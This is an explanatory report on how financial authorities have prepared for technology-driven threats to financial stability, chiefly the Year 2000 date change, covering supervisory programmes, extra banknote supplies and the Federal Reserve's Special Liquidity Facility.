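# How financial regulators have responded to technology risks to financial stability, from the Year 2000 to advanced AI

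## Financial stability, the authorities that guard it and the tools they use

Financial stability is the ability of the financial system to keep providing payments, credit and insurance through a shock. Officials mostly have economic shocks in mind, such as a property slump, a run on a bank or a government that cannot repay its debts. Since the late 1990s, though, finance ministries, central banks and supervisors (public authorities that oversee individual banks, insurers or markets and can require them to act) have several times had to prepare for a shock that starts in computers. The first was the change of date from 1999 to 2000, which many older programs could not handle. The authorities later prepared for cyber attacks, the failure of suppliers whose software many firms share, and banks' own use of artificial intelligence. In 2026 officials turned to frontier AI models, the most capable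 general-purpose models of the time, because these could find and exploit flaws in the software banks rely on.

### One firm and the whole system

In *Spotlight on financial stability* (2016), the European Central Bank (ECB) describes a stable financial system as one in which people can get into their bank accounts, businesses can make and receive payments, investors can trade, and banks can borrow from each other or from the central bank. Stability in this sense depends on these services continuing, so a bank can fail in a stable system, provided that its customers can still reach their money and another lender takes over its lending.

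Systemic risk is the risk that trouble at one or several firms disrupts the financial system as a whole and harms the economy. In 2009, during a banking crisis, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies asked for guidelines on which institutions and markets matter most. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) responded with *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009). It defines a disruption as systemic if it comes from damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously hurt the economy outside finance. A fall in share prices would count if it weakened banks so much that they cut their lending, but not if it only made households poorer. EU law now has almost the same definition, according to EUR-Lex's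 *European Systemic Risk Board*.

IMF, BIS and FSB staff proposed judging how much a firm or market matters by its size, its links with others, and whether anyone else could do its job if it stopped. For technology, the last of these is often decisive. A financial market infrastructure, meaning a shared system such as a payment network or clearing house through which firms pay and settle with one another, may have no substitute on the day it breaks. The staff also warned that the assessment can change with economic conditions, because in a weak economy the failure of a fairly unimportant firm can set off a general loss of confidence.

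A supervisor can protect the safety of each firm while neglecting the safety of the system, or the reverse. In *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*, a speech he gave as head of the BIS, Crockett (2000) compared the financial system to a portfolio of securities. A "microprudential" supervisor looks at each security separately and gives them all the same attention. A "macroprudential" supervisor cares how the whole portfolio performs, and therefore whether several securities are likely to fall together. Crockett disagreed with the maxim that the system is stable as long as every institution in it is sound. He thought this condition was stricter than necessary, since the occasional failure of a bank does little harm and trying to prevent every failure weakens market discipline. He also thought it was not enough to keep the system stable, because steps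 that make sense for each firm can do damage when all firms take them. For example, it is prudent for one bank to tighten its lending standards in a recession, but if every bank does so, the recession deepens and the loans they have already made go bad.

Similarly, a bank that learns of an intruder in another bank's network has good reason to cut its connection to that bank, and if enough banks do that, payments stop.

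Work on single firms still matters. Operational resilience is a firm's ability to keep critical services running, or restore them quickly, when its systems fail or are attacked. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework* treats firms' resilience as the foundation for the system's operational resilience, and holds that only firms can fix their own weaknesses. But a list of common weaknesses is a poor guide to where a crisis would start. Ros (2020), in *The making of a cyber crash*, reported that 14 European authorities had identified 13 weaknesses shared by many of their firms. He found no evidence that any one was more likely than the others to cause a systemic event.

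### Who does what

Within a country, three kinds of authority share responsibility for financial stability. The finance ministry proposes laws and decides whether to put taxpayers' money at risk. The central bank backs the payment system and can lend. The supervisor knows the individual firms and can inspect them. One institution may hold two of these roles.

A memorandum published by HM Treasury sets out how Britain divides these responsibilities. The Bank of England has the main operational responsibility for managing a financial crisis, while the Treasury alone decides on the use of public funds. If a firm is in danger but still solvent, the Bank can give it emergency loans when the Treasury authorises them. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority oversees markets and the treatment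 of customers.

Other jurisdictions divide these responsibilities differently. The ECB became the central supervisor of the euro area's banks in 2014. The United States has several bank supervisors and a council of agencies that looks for systemic risk. Canada has no single body that looks for systemic risk, and its authorities rely on committees and partly informal arrangements. According to the IMF's *Canada* (2026), its financial system has nonetheless stood up well to several recent tests.

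Above the national level, the ECB is almost the only authority that can give a bank orders. The FSB brings together the authorities of 24 countries and jurisdictions with the main international bodies, and its chair in 2026 was Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England (FSB, 2026). It looks for weak points in the global financial system and coordinates the response. Its decisions do not bind its members, and it says that it works by "moral suasion and peer pressure".

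The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes the international standards for bank regulation. Its decisions have no legal force either under its *Charter*, but members commit to putting the standards into their own law by an agreed date. The committee usually meets three times a year, decides by consensus and normally gives the public 90 days to comment on a draft standard. That pace is better suited to writing rules on bank capital than to responding to a flaw that attackers could use within hours.

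Since 1999, IMF staff have assessed national financial systems, including the quality of supervision and the plans for a crisis. According to the IMF's *Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP)*, countries whose financial sectors matter most to the rest of the world must undergo an assessment every five or ten years, and other countries may volunteer. In the 2025 round, IMF staff covered cyber risk in Canada, France, India, Switzerland and the euro area.

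The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which began work in 2011, watches the EU's financial system as a whole, as Crockett had wanted someone to do. It can issue recommendations and public or confidential warnings. According to Banco de España's *European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB)*, it has no binding powers over its members, but recipients of a recommendation must either act on it or explain why they have not.

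The G7 Cyber Expert Group is the only one of these bodies that deals only with technology. According to the Bundesbank's *G7 Cyber Expert Group*, it dates from 2015, usually meets five times a year, and draws its members from the finance ministries, central banks and supervisors of the G7 countries. The Bank of England, whose governor chairs the FSB, co-chairs the group with the US Treasury, so warnings from the three bodies are not three independent opinions.

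### How a technology failure becomes a financial one

A computer failure at a bank is at first a problem for that bank and its customers. It can grow into a financial crisis by stopping services, reducing confidence or drying up funding. Ros, in a paper published by the ESRB, called these the operational, confidence and financial channels. Vermeulen, Sydow and colleagues (2025) use the same three in *Cyber resilience stress testing from a macroprudential perspective*.

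In a hypothetical case, a large bank normally pays other banks 10 billion a day and receives 10 billion from them. One morning a faulty update stops it from sending payments, but it can still receive them.

Services stop first, so wages do not arrive and house sales fall through. Meanwhile the other banks keep paying the stricken bank. They began the day with 6 billion to spare between them, and by early afternoon all of it is in the stricken bank's account. The remaining 4 billion they owe it has to wait, as do payments they owe one another. The stricken bank has plenty of money but cannot lend it, because making a loan means sending a payment. Economists have measured shortfalls of this sort after a real cyber attack. Ros, drawing on the study of industrial accidents, explained why such problems spread faster than people can contain them. The systems are so complex that engineers need time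 to find out what went wrong, and so tightly linked that the damage spreads before they can.

Then confidence falls. Customers know only that their money has not moved. The bank cannot yet tell them whether it has suffered a fault or an attack, or whether its records of who owns what are still correct. Customers of other banks hear that their bank uses the same software, and some withdraw cash to be safe. Those banks are working normally, but they are losing deposits.

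In this version, funding is the last thing to become scarce. Banks that still have money keep it overnight, rather than lend it, in case they need it in the morning. Banks that are short must sell bonds in a hurry, which pushes down the price, so everyone else who holds the same bonds takes a loss and becomes more cautious. The stricken bank was technically unable to lend from the start, but the ESRB places the tipping point at the moment when important institutions whose computers still work are no longer willing to lend.

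The routes can occur in any order because each can set off either of the others. A false rumour of a hack, for example, could start with the second. The sequence usually stops before it reaches its end. If engineers restore the bank overnight, it sends the delayed payments, the money flows back and the disruption ends within about a day. Ros used the term "absorptive capacity" for the system's margin between the disruption that authorities will accept and the level that seriously harms the economy. Authorities can widen this margin by demanding more of every firm, at a cost.

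Nobody knows how likely the full sequence is. Ros concluded that service outages can disrupt the whole system, but that on the evidence so far a systemic event also requires a failure of confidence or funding. The ESRB's *Systemic cyber risk* (2020) also identified loss of confidence as the key factor in its scenario analysis. These judgements rest on hypothetical cases and near misses, because the worst incidents Ros could cite had "near-systemic consequences".

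The example also involves only one bank. The fault could instead lie with a critical third party, an outside supplier, such as a cloud company, whose failure would disrupt many financial firms at once. Several banks would then stop sending payments at the same time, and the 6 billion would be gone before midday. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF note (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), identifies shared infrastructure and common suppliers as the channels through which an incident can spread fast.

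### The tools, in order of force

1. Warn. An authority says that it sees a danger. The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier AI models* (2026) is one example, and Bailey's letter to G20 finance ministers in August 2026 on the same subject is another.
2. Convene. A convening is a meeting to which authorities call firms in order to warn them, question them or coordinate their action. Authorities also call in each other. Under the arrangements in the Bank of England's *Co-ordinating the response to disruption of financial services*, the British authorities can come together over any operational incident that might affect finance. They agree which of them leads, and in the worst cases they bring in their most senior officials.
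3. Issue guidance. This often takes the form of a supervisory expectation: what a supervisor says it wants firms to do under existing rules, without making a new rule. A bank that ignores one can expect questions at the next inspection. Some documents stop short even of this. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2026), in a statement on replacing encryption that quantum computers might break, said that it was setting neither guidance nor regulatory expectations.
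4. Examine. The supervisor inspects the firm or demands papers from it. In 2026 the ECB told euro-area banks to produce by 31 October a plan for dealing with the threat from new AI models, according to the Hindustan Times' *G20 Warned Of Growing Threat to Financial Stability*.
5. Test. Firms or authorities act out a failure to see what breaks. In May 2026 the G7 group rehearsed a large cyber attack on all seven countries at once, with finance ministries, central banks and supervisors taking part, as the US Treasury (2026) announced.
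6. Lend. A liquidity backstop is a central bank's promise to lend if firms cannot borrow in the market. In the invented case, a central bank that lent the other banks 4 billion would clear the queue of payments that same afternoon. It would not repair the software.
7. Legislate. Parliaments pass laws, and supervisors write binding rules under them. In March 2026 the British authorities announced tighter requirements on how firms prepare for, respond to and report disruption, which Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, describes as going further than the country's 2021 rules.

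The ranking is rough. Lending ranks high because the authority commits its own money, but a loan does not require any work from a bank's engineers, and a blunt question from a supervisor may get a system fixed years before a law would. The ranking does show how little the international bodies can do alone. The FSB, the Basel Committee, the ESRB and the G7 group can issue warnings, convene meetings, give advice and run exercises. For anything stronger, they depend on national authorities and, in Europe, on the ECB and the EU's lawmakers.

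### Four questions for every case

To describe how the authorities responded to a technology risk, we need to know whom they called together and whether they left anyone out, such as small banks, foreign supervisors or software suppliers. We also need to know what they asked firms to do, by when, and with what penalty for not doing it. Finally, we need to know what the authorities did themselves, since telling banks to prepare takes fewer resources than printing extra banknotes or opening a lending facility.

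The fourth question, how anyone could tell whether it worked, is much the hardest. When a feared date or threat passes quietly, the preparations may have succeeded, or there may never have been much to fear. Judging this is easier if someone has said beforehand how much disruption would count as failure. The ESRB argues that authorities must do this before they can draw conclusions about financial stability from a cyber stress test. One such standard is that financial market infrastructures should be running again within two hours. Ros traced it to an American paper written after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and thought it too crude, since a single figure does not reflect when in the day or month the system fails. Without a standard, the remaining evidence is weaker: whether firms did what the authorities asked, whether rehearsals exposed faults that someone then fixed, and whether firms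 or countries that prepared less fared worse.

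## The Year 2000 date change: how regulators organised banks and each other

Many computers in the 1990s stored only the last two digits of a year, so 1998 became "98". Programmers had adopted this practice when memory and processing time were scarce. From 1 January 2000, these computers might treat "00" as 1900. A program calculating the length of a loan from 1998 to 2003, for example, would subtract 98 from 3 and get minus 95 years. It might then stop, or continue and pass the wrong figure to the next computer.

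Repairing a single date was easy, but finding every date in every program and then testing the repaired programs together was hard. To repair a date, a programmer could widen the year to four digits, or leave it at two and add a rule for working out the century. Switzer (2000), in *FDIC's Year 2000 Efforts*, describes the usual rule, known as windowing, in which the program reads 50 to 99 as 1950 to 1999 and 00 to 49 as 2000 to 2049. This repair was temporary, because the same confusion returns once dates pass 2049.

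Financial software uses dates constantly, and financial firms depend on each other's computers. Patrikis (1998), in *Mr. Patrikis discusses the implications of the Year 2000 computer problem*, showed Congress how far this dependence went by following the trades of an imaginary American mutual fund. To buy a foreign share, the fund needed dealers, a stock exchange, a price service, a custodian bank with its local agents, a securities depository and a payment system in each currency. The two big American payment systems, Fedwire and CHIPS, together moved about $3 trillion a day. Banks relied heavily on one network, SWIFT, for payment messages across borders.

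Patrikis pointed out that a backup computer centre, which protects a bank if a fire destroys its main one, would not help if both ran the same software. He also expected some firms to avoid trades that would settle in the first days of January, which could disturb markets before any computer failed. Ferguson (1999), in *Mr Ferguson remarks on the international millennium challenge*, was less worried about faults spreading through the payment system, because banks and payment operators already checked payment orders and limited their exposure to each other. He thought a loss of confidence might be the most serious consequence.

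### The Round Table and the Joint Year 2000 Council

On 8 April 1998 the BIS brought together more than 200 senior executives from 52 countries, from telecommunications and computer companies as well as banks and public authorities. The four sponsors were the international committees for banking supervision, payment systems, insurance supervision and securities regulation. Widespread testing had not yet begun, with less than 21 months left before 2000, according to the BIS's *Global Round Table on the Year 2000* (1998).

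The sponsors wanted company boards to prioritise the work, firms to share their test results, and every supervisor to set up a programme for judging whether its firms were ready. They also asked electricity and telephone companies to prepare, since banks could not operate without them. They advised against spending time on legally binding certificates from software sellers, because banks had to test the products anyway. A product that worked in the seller's laboratory could still fail in a bank's own system.

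At the close of the meeting, the four committees set up the Joint Year 2000 Council. Each committee supplied three members, and Patrikis, from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, chaired the council (BIS, 1998). The members came from countries including Belgium, Chile, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. A month later the G7 finance ministers asked the council to monitor preparations in the financial industry worldwide.

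The council had no power to make anyone prepare. Patrikis told Congress that it would not become a global regulator, and Ferguson, a Federal Reserve governor who succeeded him as chairman, noted that it had no examiners. Instead, Patrikis wrote to almost 600 officials in over 170 countries, asking each country to fill in a web page with its contacts, preparations and payment system testing dates. If a country did not reply, the council would leave its page blank for investors to see. He called this "an exercise in peer pressure". But he did not want to criticise particular countries in public, because he was still trying to win their cooperation and his information was incomplete.

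By January 1999 the council had a list of more than 600 regulators and had been in touch with officials from over 100 countries through regional meetings. It had also published papers on how to assess a bank's preparations, how to test and how to share information. The papers were mainly for supervisors who had started late and could borrow methods from those who had already begun.

In its action plan of January 1999, the Joint Year 2000 Council (1999) urged firms to change repaired systems only when essential, because any change could introduce new errors. It also asked legislators and regulators to delay new rules until after the date change if they could. American bank regulators, for example, did not change the contents of the quarterly report that every bank files for the first quarter of 2000, according to FFIEC's *Annual Report 1999* (2000).

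In February the council considered what authorities should do if repairs failed. BIS's *Guidance on Year 2000 contingency planning for financial market authorities* (1999) announced separate advice for banking, insurance and securities supervisors and for those who oversee payment systems. It covered communicating with the public, sharing information between authorities and possible funding shortages.

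Large banks and securities firms had their own body, the Global 2000 Coordinating Group. It grew from over 75 institutions in 18 countries in June 1998 to 244 in 53 countries by January 1999. The group wrote a standard form for firms to disclose their progress, and it assessed the readiness of whole countries, including their power and water supplies. It did not publish these assessments but showed them to selected officials in the countries concerned.

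Firms also had reasons to keep quiet. Patrikis expected lawyers to stop well-prepared firms from promising too much, and other firms to hide how unready they were to protect their business. He doubted that reliable information on individual firms would ever become public. Testing offered better evidence, but the council could not compel firms to test either. At a second round table in July 1999, it learned that relatively few firms had taken part in SWIFT's mandatory tests. According to BIS's *Joint Year 2000 Council's Round Table meeting indicates progress on readiness* (1999), the council urged national supervisors to consider checking whether their firms had tested successfully.

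### The American supervisory programme

The United States had five federal agencies for banks, savings institutions and credit unions. They worked through a joint body, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC). In May 1997 the FFIEC told institutions to organise the work in five phases:

1. Awareness: managers learn what the problem is and set up a project.
2. Assessment: staff list the firm's systems and find those at risk.
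3. Renovation: programmers repair or replace them.
4. Validation: staff test the results.
5. Implementation: the firm certifies the repaired systems and puts them to use.

Banks then had to meet a series of deadlines, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) listed in *Year 2000 Readiness Assessments* (1998). The FDIC insures bank deposits and at that time supervised nearly 6,000 banks. Banks had to write their testing plans by 30 June 1998 and start testing their most important systems by 1 September. By 30 September they had to have largely finished assessing whether their main customers and trading partners would be ready, because a borrower whose computers failed might not repay. They had to have nearly finished internal testing by the end of the year and started testing with outside parties by the end of March 1999. They had to finish testing the most important systems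 by 30 June 1999, which left six months to deal with any problems.

Examiners then visited every bank and gave it one of three ratings. By the spring of 1999, a bank was rated "Satisfactory" if, among other things, it was on course to meet the June deadline, "Needs Improvement" if it was likely to miss the deadline, and "Unsatisfactory" if it missed the deadline by more than 30 days. Serious gaps in a bank's backup plans or in its checks on customers could also lower its rating.

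After the first round of examinations, regulators rated about 96% of American banks as satisfactory, according to GAO's *Year 2000* (1999), a report by the General Accounting Office, the audit office of Congress. The FDIC finished its second round in March 1999. Of the 5,867 institutions it supervised, 5,709 were satisfactory, 144 needed improvement and 14 were unsatisfactory, according to FDIC's *Year 2000 Readiness Assessments* (1999).

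If a bank received a poor rating, the FDIC could refuse its applications, fine it and lower its general rating for management. The bank might also have to pay more for deposit insurance. In October 1998 the regulators turned much of their earlier advice into minimum standards. A law firm's commentary in Mondaq (1999) observed that the regulators' "should's" had become "shall's". The OCC (1998), the supervisor of national banks, explained that a bank had to involve its board, adopt a project plan and meet specific testing deadlines.

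By then, regulators had already begun to sanction banks. American Banker's *OCC, FDIC Move Against Banks Said to Be Lagging* reported that the OCC had taken formal action against six banks and one company that provided services to banks, and informal, unpublicised action against several hundred more. The FDIC had issued cease-and-desist orders to seven banks and used milder measures in 233 other cases. Formal action thus reached fewer than 1% of banks. In April 1999, the FDIC said it would generally seek a formal order against any bank rated below satisfactory.

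Compliance Action's *Oops! Y2K Snafu* (1999) reported that the FDIC's inspector general had found the agency's examinations inadequate for judging whether banks were ready. The inspector general's staff reviewed 469 assessments and pressed for clearer instructions to examiners and better records of how examiners reached their conclusions. The FDIC responded by having people outside the project check a sample of the ratings it gave banks. Even an accurate rating mainly showed that a bank was following the programme, since examiners did not repair or test the software themselves.

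The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) relied more on disclosure. It required brokerage firms to file a form describing their preparations and published the forms on its website. In October 1998 the SEC (1998) charged 37 firms with failing to file all or part of the form, and the industry's own regulator acted against 59 more for filing late. Nineteen of the SEC's cases were settled, with fines of $5,000 to $25,000 each. The penalties were for missing paperwork and did not show whether a firm's computers worked.

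The SEC later set a November 1999 deadline for firms to have their computers ready. On 31 August, 23 of the roughly 8,300 registered brokerage firms, and one transfer agent (a firm that keeps records of who owns a company's shares), reported that their main systems were not ready. By mid-November, all 24 had certified that their systems were ready, according to the SEC's *Disclosure Documents Indicate All Broker Dealers and Non-Bank Transfer Agents Ready* (1999). Firms that missed the deadline risked legal action that could have shut them down before the new year, according to Financial Planning's *Brokers, Transfer Agents Said to be Y2K Ready* (1999).

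### Foreign firms and a rehearsal in Europe

GAO staff also visited seven large American banks and securities firms. All seven said they had repaired and tested nearly all their systems by the end of 1998, and they were now checking the organisations they did business with. One had more than 15,000 business relationships worldwide and considered 4,000 of them critical. It sent questionnaires to the 450 or so most important partners and began visiting them.

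Foreign firms were further behind than American ones, and four of the seven that GAO staff visited expected to finish three to six months later. Banks in France and Germany had given priority to the euro, which arrived in January 1999 and required changes to many of the same systems. They argued that their work on the euro would help them prepare for the date change, because it had left them with lists of their systems, places to test them and experienced teams. American and British officials accepted that large banks could manage both projects but worried about small and medium-sized ones.

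Supervision abroad also looked lighter. American bank regulators had issued at least 11 statements of guidance, while their counterparts in France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Britain had issued one or two each. Those regulators generally had not ordered firms to check whether their customers and trading partners would be ready. But GAO staff relied on interviews and secondary sources for the comparison, and the number of guidance papers is a poor measure of how well a bank has repaired its software. Germany and Britain usually left bank examinations to outside auditors, so a smaller programme at the regulator did not necessarily mean less checking.

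The euro's launch was also a rehearsal for the date change, and it exposed a weakness in communication that testing could not fix. Banks had arranged a shared electronic display for reporting problems over the changeover weekend, but some that had trouble processing transactions did not use it. Many firms kept making their payments without knowing whether they would receive what others owed them. An American banking official told GAO that the trouble could have been more serious if American institutions had not done so. Several financial firms concluded that someone had to collect reliable news during the date change, and they suggested that regulators do it, since regulators could telephone their counterparts in other countries.

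### Australia's council and communications centre

Australia's regulators ran their programme through a standing Council of Financial Regulators. The Reserve Bank of Australia, the central bank, chaired it. The other members were the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervised banks and insurers, and the securities regulator. The council kept supervision consistent and dealt with industry groups, APRA monitored individual institutions, and the Reserve Bank helped test the payment system.

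Costello (1999) explained in *Year 2000 Preparedness in the Australian Financial Sector* that APRA required detailed quarterly reports partly to make sure that boards and senior managers dealt with the problem. APRA made less use of threats than the American agencies. Laker said in *Year 2000 Preparations in the Australian Financial System* that APRA had wide-ranging powers but was "not expecting to use them".

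The authorities put much of their effort into openness. A 1999 "Good Samaritan" law addressed the legal fears Patrikis had described and was meant to make it easier for firms to disclose their progress. The Council of Financial Regulators also published a booklet on the industry's preparations and updated it several times. By September, its *Year 2000 Preparations in the Australian Banking and Financial System* (1999) was telling the public that the system was ready and deposits were safe.

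The test results, though limited, supported this. Participants in the national payments test reported no date problems. Costello (1999) reports in *Update on Year 2000 Preparedness in the Australian Financial Sector* that in a futures exchange test in July, 22 participants found one minor fault and fixed it the same day.

For the night of the date change, the Reserve Bank and APRA set up a joint communications centre. Banks and payment companies sent it status reports at fixed times, and it could pass news to the government and back to the industry. Firms were expected to report even when nothing was wrong, which banks in Europe did not have to do. In the United States, each of the five agencies opened its own centre. The agencies kept in touch with one another and staffed a finance desk at the White House's coordination centre.

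### What happened on 1 January 2000

The first trouble came in the last week of December 1999, when more than 10,000 HSBC card terminals in Britain stopped working because they checked dates four days ahead and could not recognise the year 2000. Computerworld's *Y2K* (1999) reported that the bank faced legal action from thousands of retailers.

At 2 a.m. on 1 January 2000 in Sydney, when it was still morning on 31 December in New York, the governor of the Reserve Bank announced that the signs were good. The centre had processed two rounds of reports without finding a date problem, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia and APRA's *The Year 2000* (2000). The centre continued monitoring around the clock for another five days.

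Later that day the American regulators (the Federal Reserve, FDIC, NCUA, OCC and OTS) said in *Insured Financial Institutions Operating Normally Following Century Date Change* (2000) that they had detected no significant disruption. Cards, cheques and cash machines were working, and the Federal Reserve had more than enough extra banknotes ready. In London, the Bank of England's *Year 2000* (2000) described a few minor glitches that firms had quickly resolved.

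The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which had coordinated national efforts under United Nations auspices, reported that the world's companies had spent an estimated $200 billion on the problem. The FDIC spent over $105 million on its own computers and its supervision of banks. In *The Reserve Bank's Role in Preparations for the Year 2000* (1999), the Reserve Bank of Australia put the cost of its own project at about A$5 million, most of it for existing staff who had moved from other work.

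### Whether the effort was necessary

People soon asked what the spending had achieved, but the quiet weekend alone could not show this. Marine Link (2000) quoted a newspaper that called the date change "the most over-hyped disaster since the release of 'Godzilla'". The FFIEC's chairman, Laurence Meyer, took the quiet weekend as proof that banks and supervisors had prepared well.

The critics' better argument was that some countries had spent far less than others, or started much later, and seemed to have had no more trouble. If so, the countries that spent heavily could have spent less.

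The Cooperation Center's staff replied that the gap in spending was smaller than it looked. They calculated an index of spending for 50 countries, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each, which ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. This is a poor defence, because Sweden's adjusted figure is still about 160 times Bulgaria's. The staff added that some countries' costs were more visible than others', which is plausible, given that the cost of a project like the Reserve Bank's was mostly wages that the bank would have paid anyway.

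Their best reply was that the work had become much cheaper. In 1996, experts put the cost of repairing business software at $1 to $2 per line of code and expected it to rise above $4 as programmers became scarce. Instead, automatic tools cut it to a few cents. Late starters could also learn from earlier tests which equipment was likely to fail, and skip the rest. The fall in price could account for much of the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria. Late starters' reliance on earlier work also weakens the critics' inference, since not every country could have waited for another to go first. The early starters may still have spent too much.

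The case for making year 2000 repairs is stronger in finance than in some other industries. The Cooperation Center's staff found that when computer chips inside power stations and telephone exchanges mishandled the date, the service often continued and managers merely received incorrect information. Many people had feared that such failures would cut off supplies. The staff believed, however, that many financial and business systems would have stopped completely without repairs. Some evidence supports them, including the trouble caused by the missed fault in the HSBC terminals. Programmers had written much of Fedwire's software in the previous five years with the year 2000 in mind, but Patrikis reported that it still contained some older code that could not handle the date, and that rigorous testing had been needed to complete the repairs.

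Nobody has a group of unprepared banks to compare with the rest. In the United States, supervisors had spent two years making sure that no such group existed. There was also no detailed standard for success, though Ferguson had offered a rough one a year in advance, which was whether firms could do business on 3 January 2000 and whether the public believed that they could. The industry met that standard, but this does not show how much of the $200 billion was needed.

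Part of the money also paid for work that banks should have done anyway. Before the project, many had only limited plans for a computer failure, according to Switzer, the FDIC's deputy inspector general. In March 2000 the FFIEC (2000) urged banks to apply what they had learned to other technology risks. Switzer asked the FDIC to use its database of the companies that supplied banks with software and computer services for such risks too, so that supervisors would know which banks to call if a supplier failed.

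## The Year 2000 date change: cash and emergency lending

By the spring of 1999, many American banks and securities dealers trusted their own computer repairs but could not check everyone else's. They responded by doing less business around the new year, with fewer trades, fewer new securities and tighter limits on lending. Drossos and Hilton (2000), in *The Federal Reserve's Contingency Financing Plan for the Century Date Change*, explain how this caution could have caused a funding shortage even if every computer worked.

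### How caution could cause a shortage

A securities dealer keeps a large stock of government bonds so that it can sell when customers want to buy. It pays for the bonds with borrowed money, much of it overnight, usually through repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, the dealer sells bonds to a lender and promises to buy them back the next day at a slightly higher price, which is in effect a loan with the bonds as security. Every morning the dealer has to repay the previous day's lenders and find new ones.

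Suppose a pension fund that normally lends a dealer $1 billion in this way decides on 30 December to keep the money in its own account for a few days, in case something goes wrong. It loses a little interest and avoids a risk it cannot measure. But if all the dealer's lenders do the same, the dealer must offer a far higher interest rate, sell bonds in a hurry or default. Other dealers need money the same morning, so the rate rises for them too. Crockett's example of banks all tightening their lending in a recession works the same way.

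Peter Fisher, who ran the market operations of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, saw a risk of "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Fisher (1999), in *Money Market and the Century Date Change*, warned that if enough firms stopped trading, even a modest shock could disrupt the markets, whether or not it involved computers. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, was also more worried about how people would react than about computer failures. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Greenspan Says Fear Could Be Worst Y2K Bug*, he called the risk of a large-scale breakdown "negligible" and advised Americans to prepare as they would for a long weekend.

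By the summer of 1999, banks worried about the date change were already charging more for loans that would leave them without their money at the turn of the year. *Y2K Options and the Liquidity Premium in Treasury Bond Markets* (Sundaresan and Wang, 2006) found that on 28 June banks charged each other 0.14 percentage points more for a six-month loan than for a three-month one. Two days later, when six-month loans began to run up to the new year, the difference was 0.28 points. Three-month loans reached the same point on 29 September, and the difference between three-month and one-month rates jumped from 0.13 to 0.68 points in a day.

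The Federal Reserve kept short-term interest rates near its target by adding money to the banking system or taking it out, mostly through repos with dealers. If dealers withdrew from the market, it might be unable to add money just when banks needed more. On 24 August, Greenspan raised this problem with the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Federal Open Market Committee Meeting of August 24, 1999* (1999), he thought a serious market event very unlikely, but he did not want the Federal Reserve's own rules to stop it from responding.

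### Extra banknotes

The simplest preparation was to print more money. In 1998 the Federal Reserve decided to raise its stock of banknotes from $150 billion to $200 billion, according to American Banker's *Fed will squirrel away 50b of cash for year 2000 jitters*. Officials expected people to take out some extra cash for groceries, as they do before a hurricane, in case the cash machines didn't work, but not to empty their accounts.

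That year's order to the printers was for 11 billion notes with a face value of $267 billion, including the notes needed for ordinary business. By August 1999 the Federal Reserve (1999) expected to have well over $200 billion in its vaults at the end of the year, enough to replace all of the about $170 billion in notes circulating in the United States.

The Federal Reserve printed large amounts of cash while telling people they did not need it, which some observers saw as a contradiction. Federal Reserve governor Kelley (1999), in *Year 2000 progress*, told Congress that it was not, because the central bank had a duty to supply as much currency as the public wanted, even if he thought the public was wrong to want it.

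Any bank could order notes and pay their face value from its account at the Federal Reserve. In the last quarter of 1999, banks and similar institutions took about $80 billion, compared with $23 billion a year earlier, according to Banker & Tradesman's *Federal Reserve Reports Just One Year 2000 Glitch* (2000). Their customers wanted little of it, and in December banks' surplus cash was three times the normal amount, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As Y2K Fears Subside, So Do Cash Demands*. In the first week of January, armoured trucks queued at the Federal Reserve's branches to return the notes, according to American Banker's *Fed recalls extra Y2K cash* (2000).

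The cash programme made the funding problem harder. A bank that buys $1 billion of notes has $1 billion less in the account from which it pays other banks. Fisher put the total in those accounts at $25 billion to $30 billion around a normal year-end, so they could not have covered orders of $80 billion. The Federal Reserve therefore had to keep adding money to these accounts, and to do so it needed dealers willing to trade.

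### A lending facility for banks

Banks could already borrow from the Federal Reserve through its discount window, usually overnight and at a rate below the Fed's target for loans between banks. Few did, because a bank first had to show that it had tried to borrow everywhere else, and asking around revealed that it was short of money.

On 21 May 1999 the Federal Reserve proposed a temporary alternative, the Special Liquidity Facility. It hoped that banks with this support would feel able to promise loans to other firms over the new year (*Request for comment on the Century Date Change Special Liquidity Facility*, 1999). Only three of the 93 comments it received opposed the idea. It approved the facility on 20 July and opened it on 1 October, a month earlier than planned, because commenters had asked for more time. The facility closed on 7 April 2000.

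The Yale Program on Financial Stability's *United States*, a case study of the facility, sets out the terms:

- Eligibility: any bank or other deposit-taking institution that its regional Reserve Bank judged to be sound. The first draft had excluded institutions with too little capital, but commenters warned that a refusal could itself frighten depositors.
- Price: 1.5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's target for the overnight rate between banks. This came to 6.75% in October, 7% from 16 November and 7.25% from 2 February.
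- Security: the same assets that the discount window accepted.
- Conditions: a bank did not have to try other lenders first, and it could keep the loan until the facility closed.

About 70% of the comments asked for a lower interest rate. Some warned that a rate 1.5 percentage points above the federal funds target would keep banks away until they were in serious trouble. The Federal Reserve kept the rate because it wanted banks to arrange their own funding where they could. According to Kelley, it had also written to every bank in the country to encourage any that might need a loan to complete the paperwork and provide collateral early, before other banks applied.

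Borrowing peaked at $1.2 billion on 30 December, and fewer than a dozen banks sought these loans over the last weekend of the year. Some borrowers were large banks with no sign of trouble. On a few days when market rates rose late in the afternoon, they borrowed from the facility and lent the money on, which helped bring the market rate down. Others seem to have needed the money themselves. The Federal Reserve later counted 42 cases in which an institution borrowed for between two and ten days and 14 in which it borrowed for longer, and inferred that some sound institutions had been unable to find cheaper money in the market. In 2003 it redesigned the discount window on similar terms, with a higher rate and no requirement that banks try elsewhere first.

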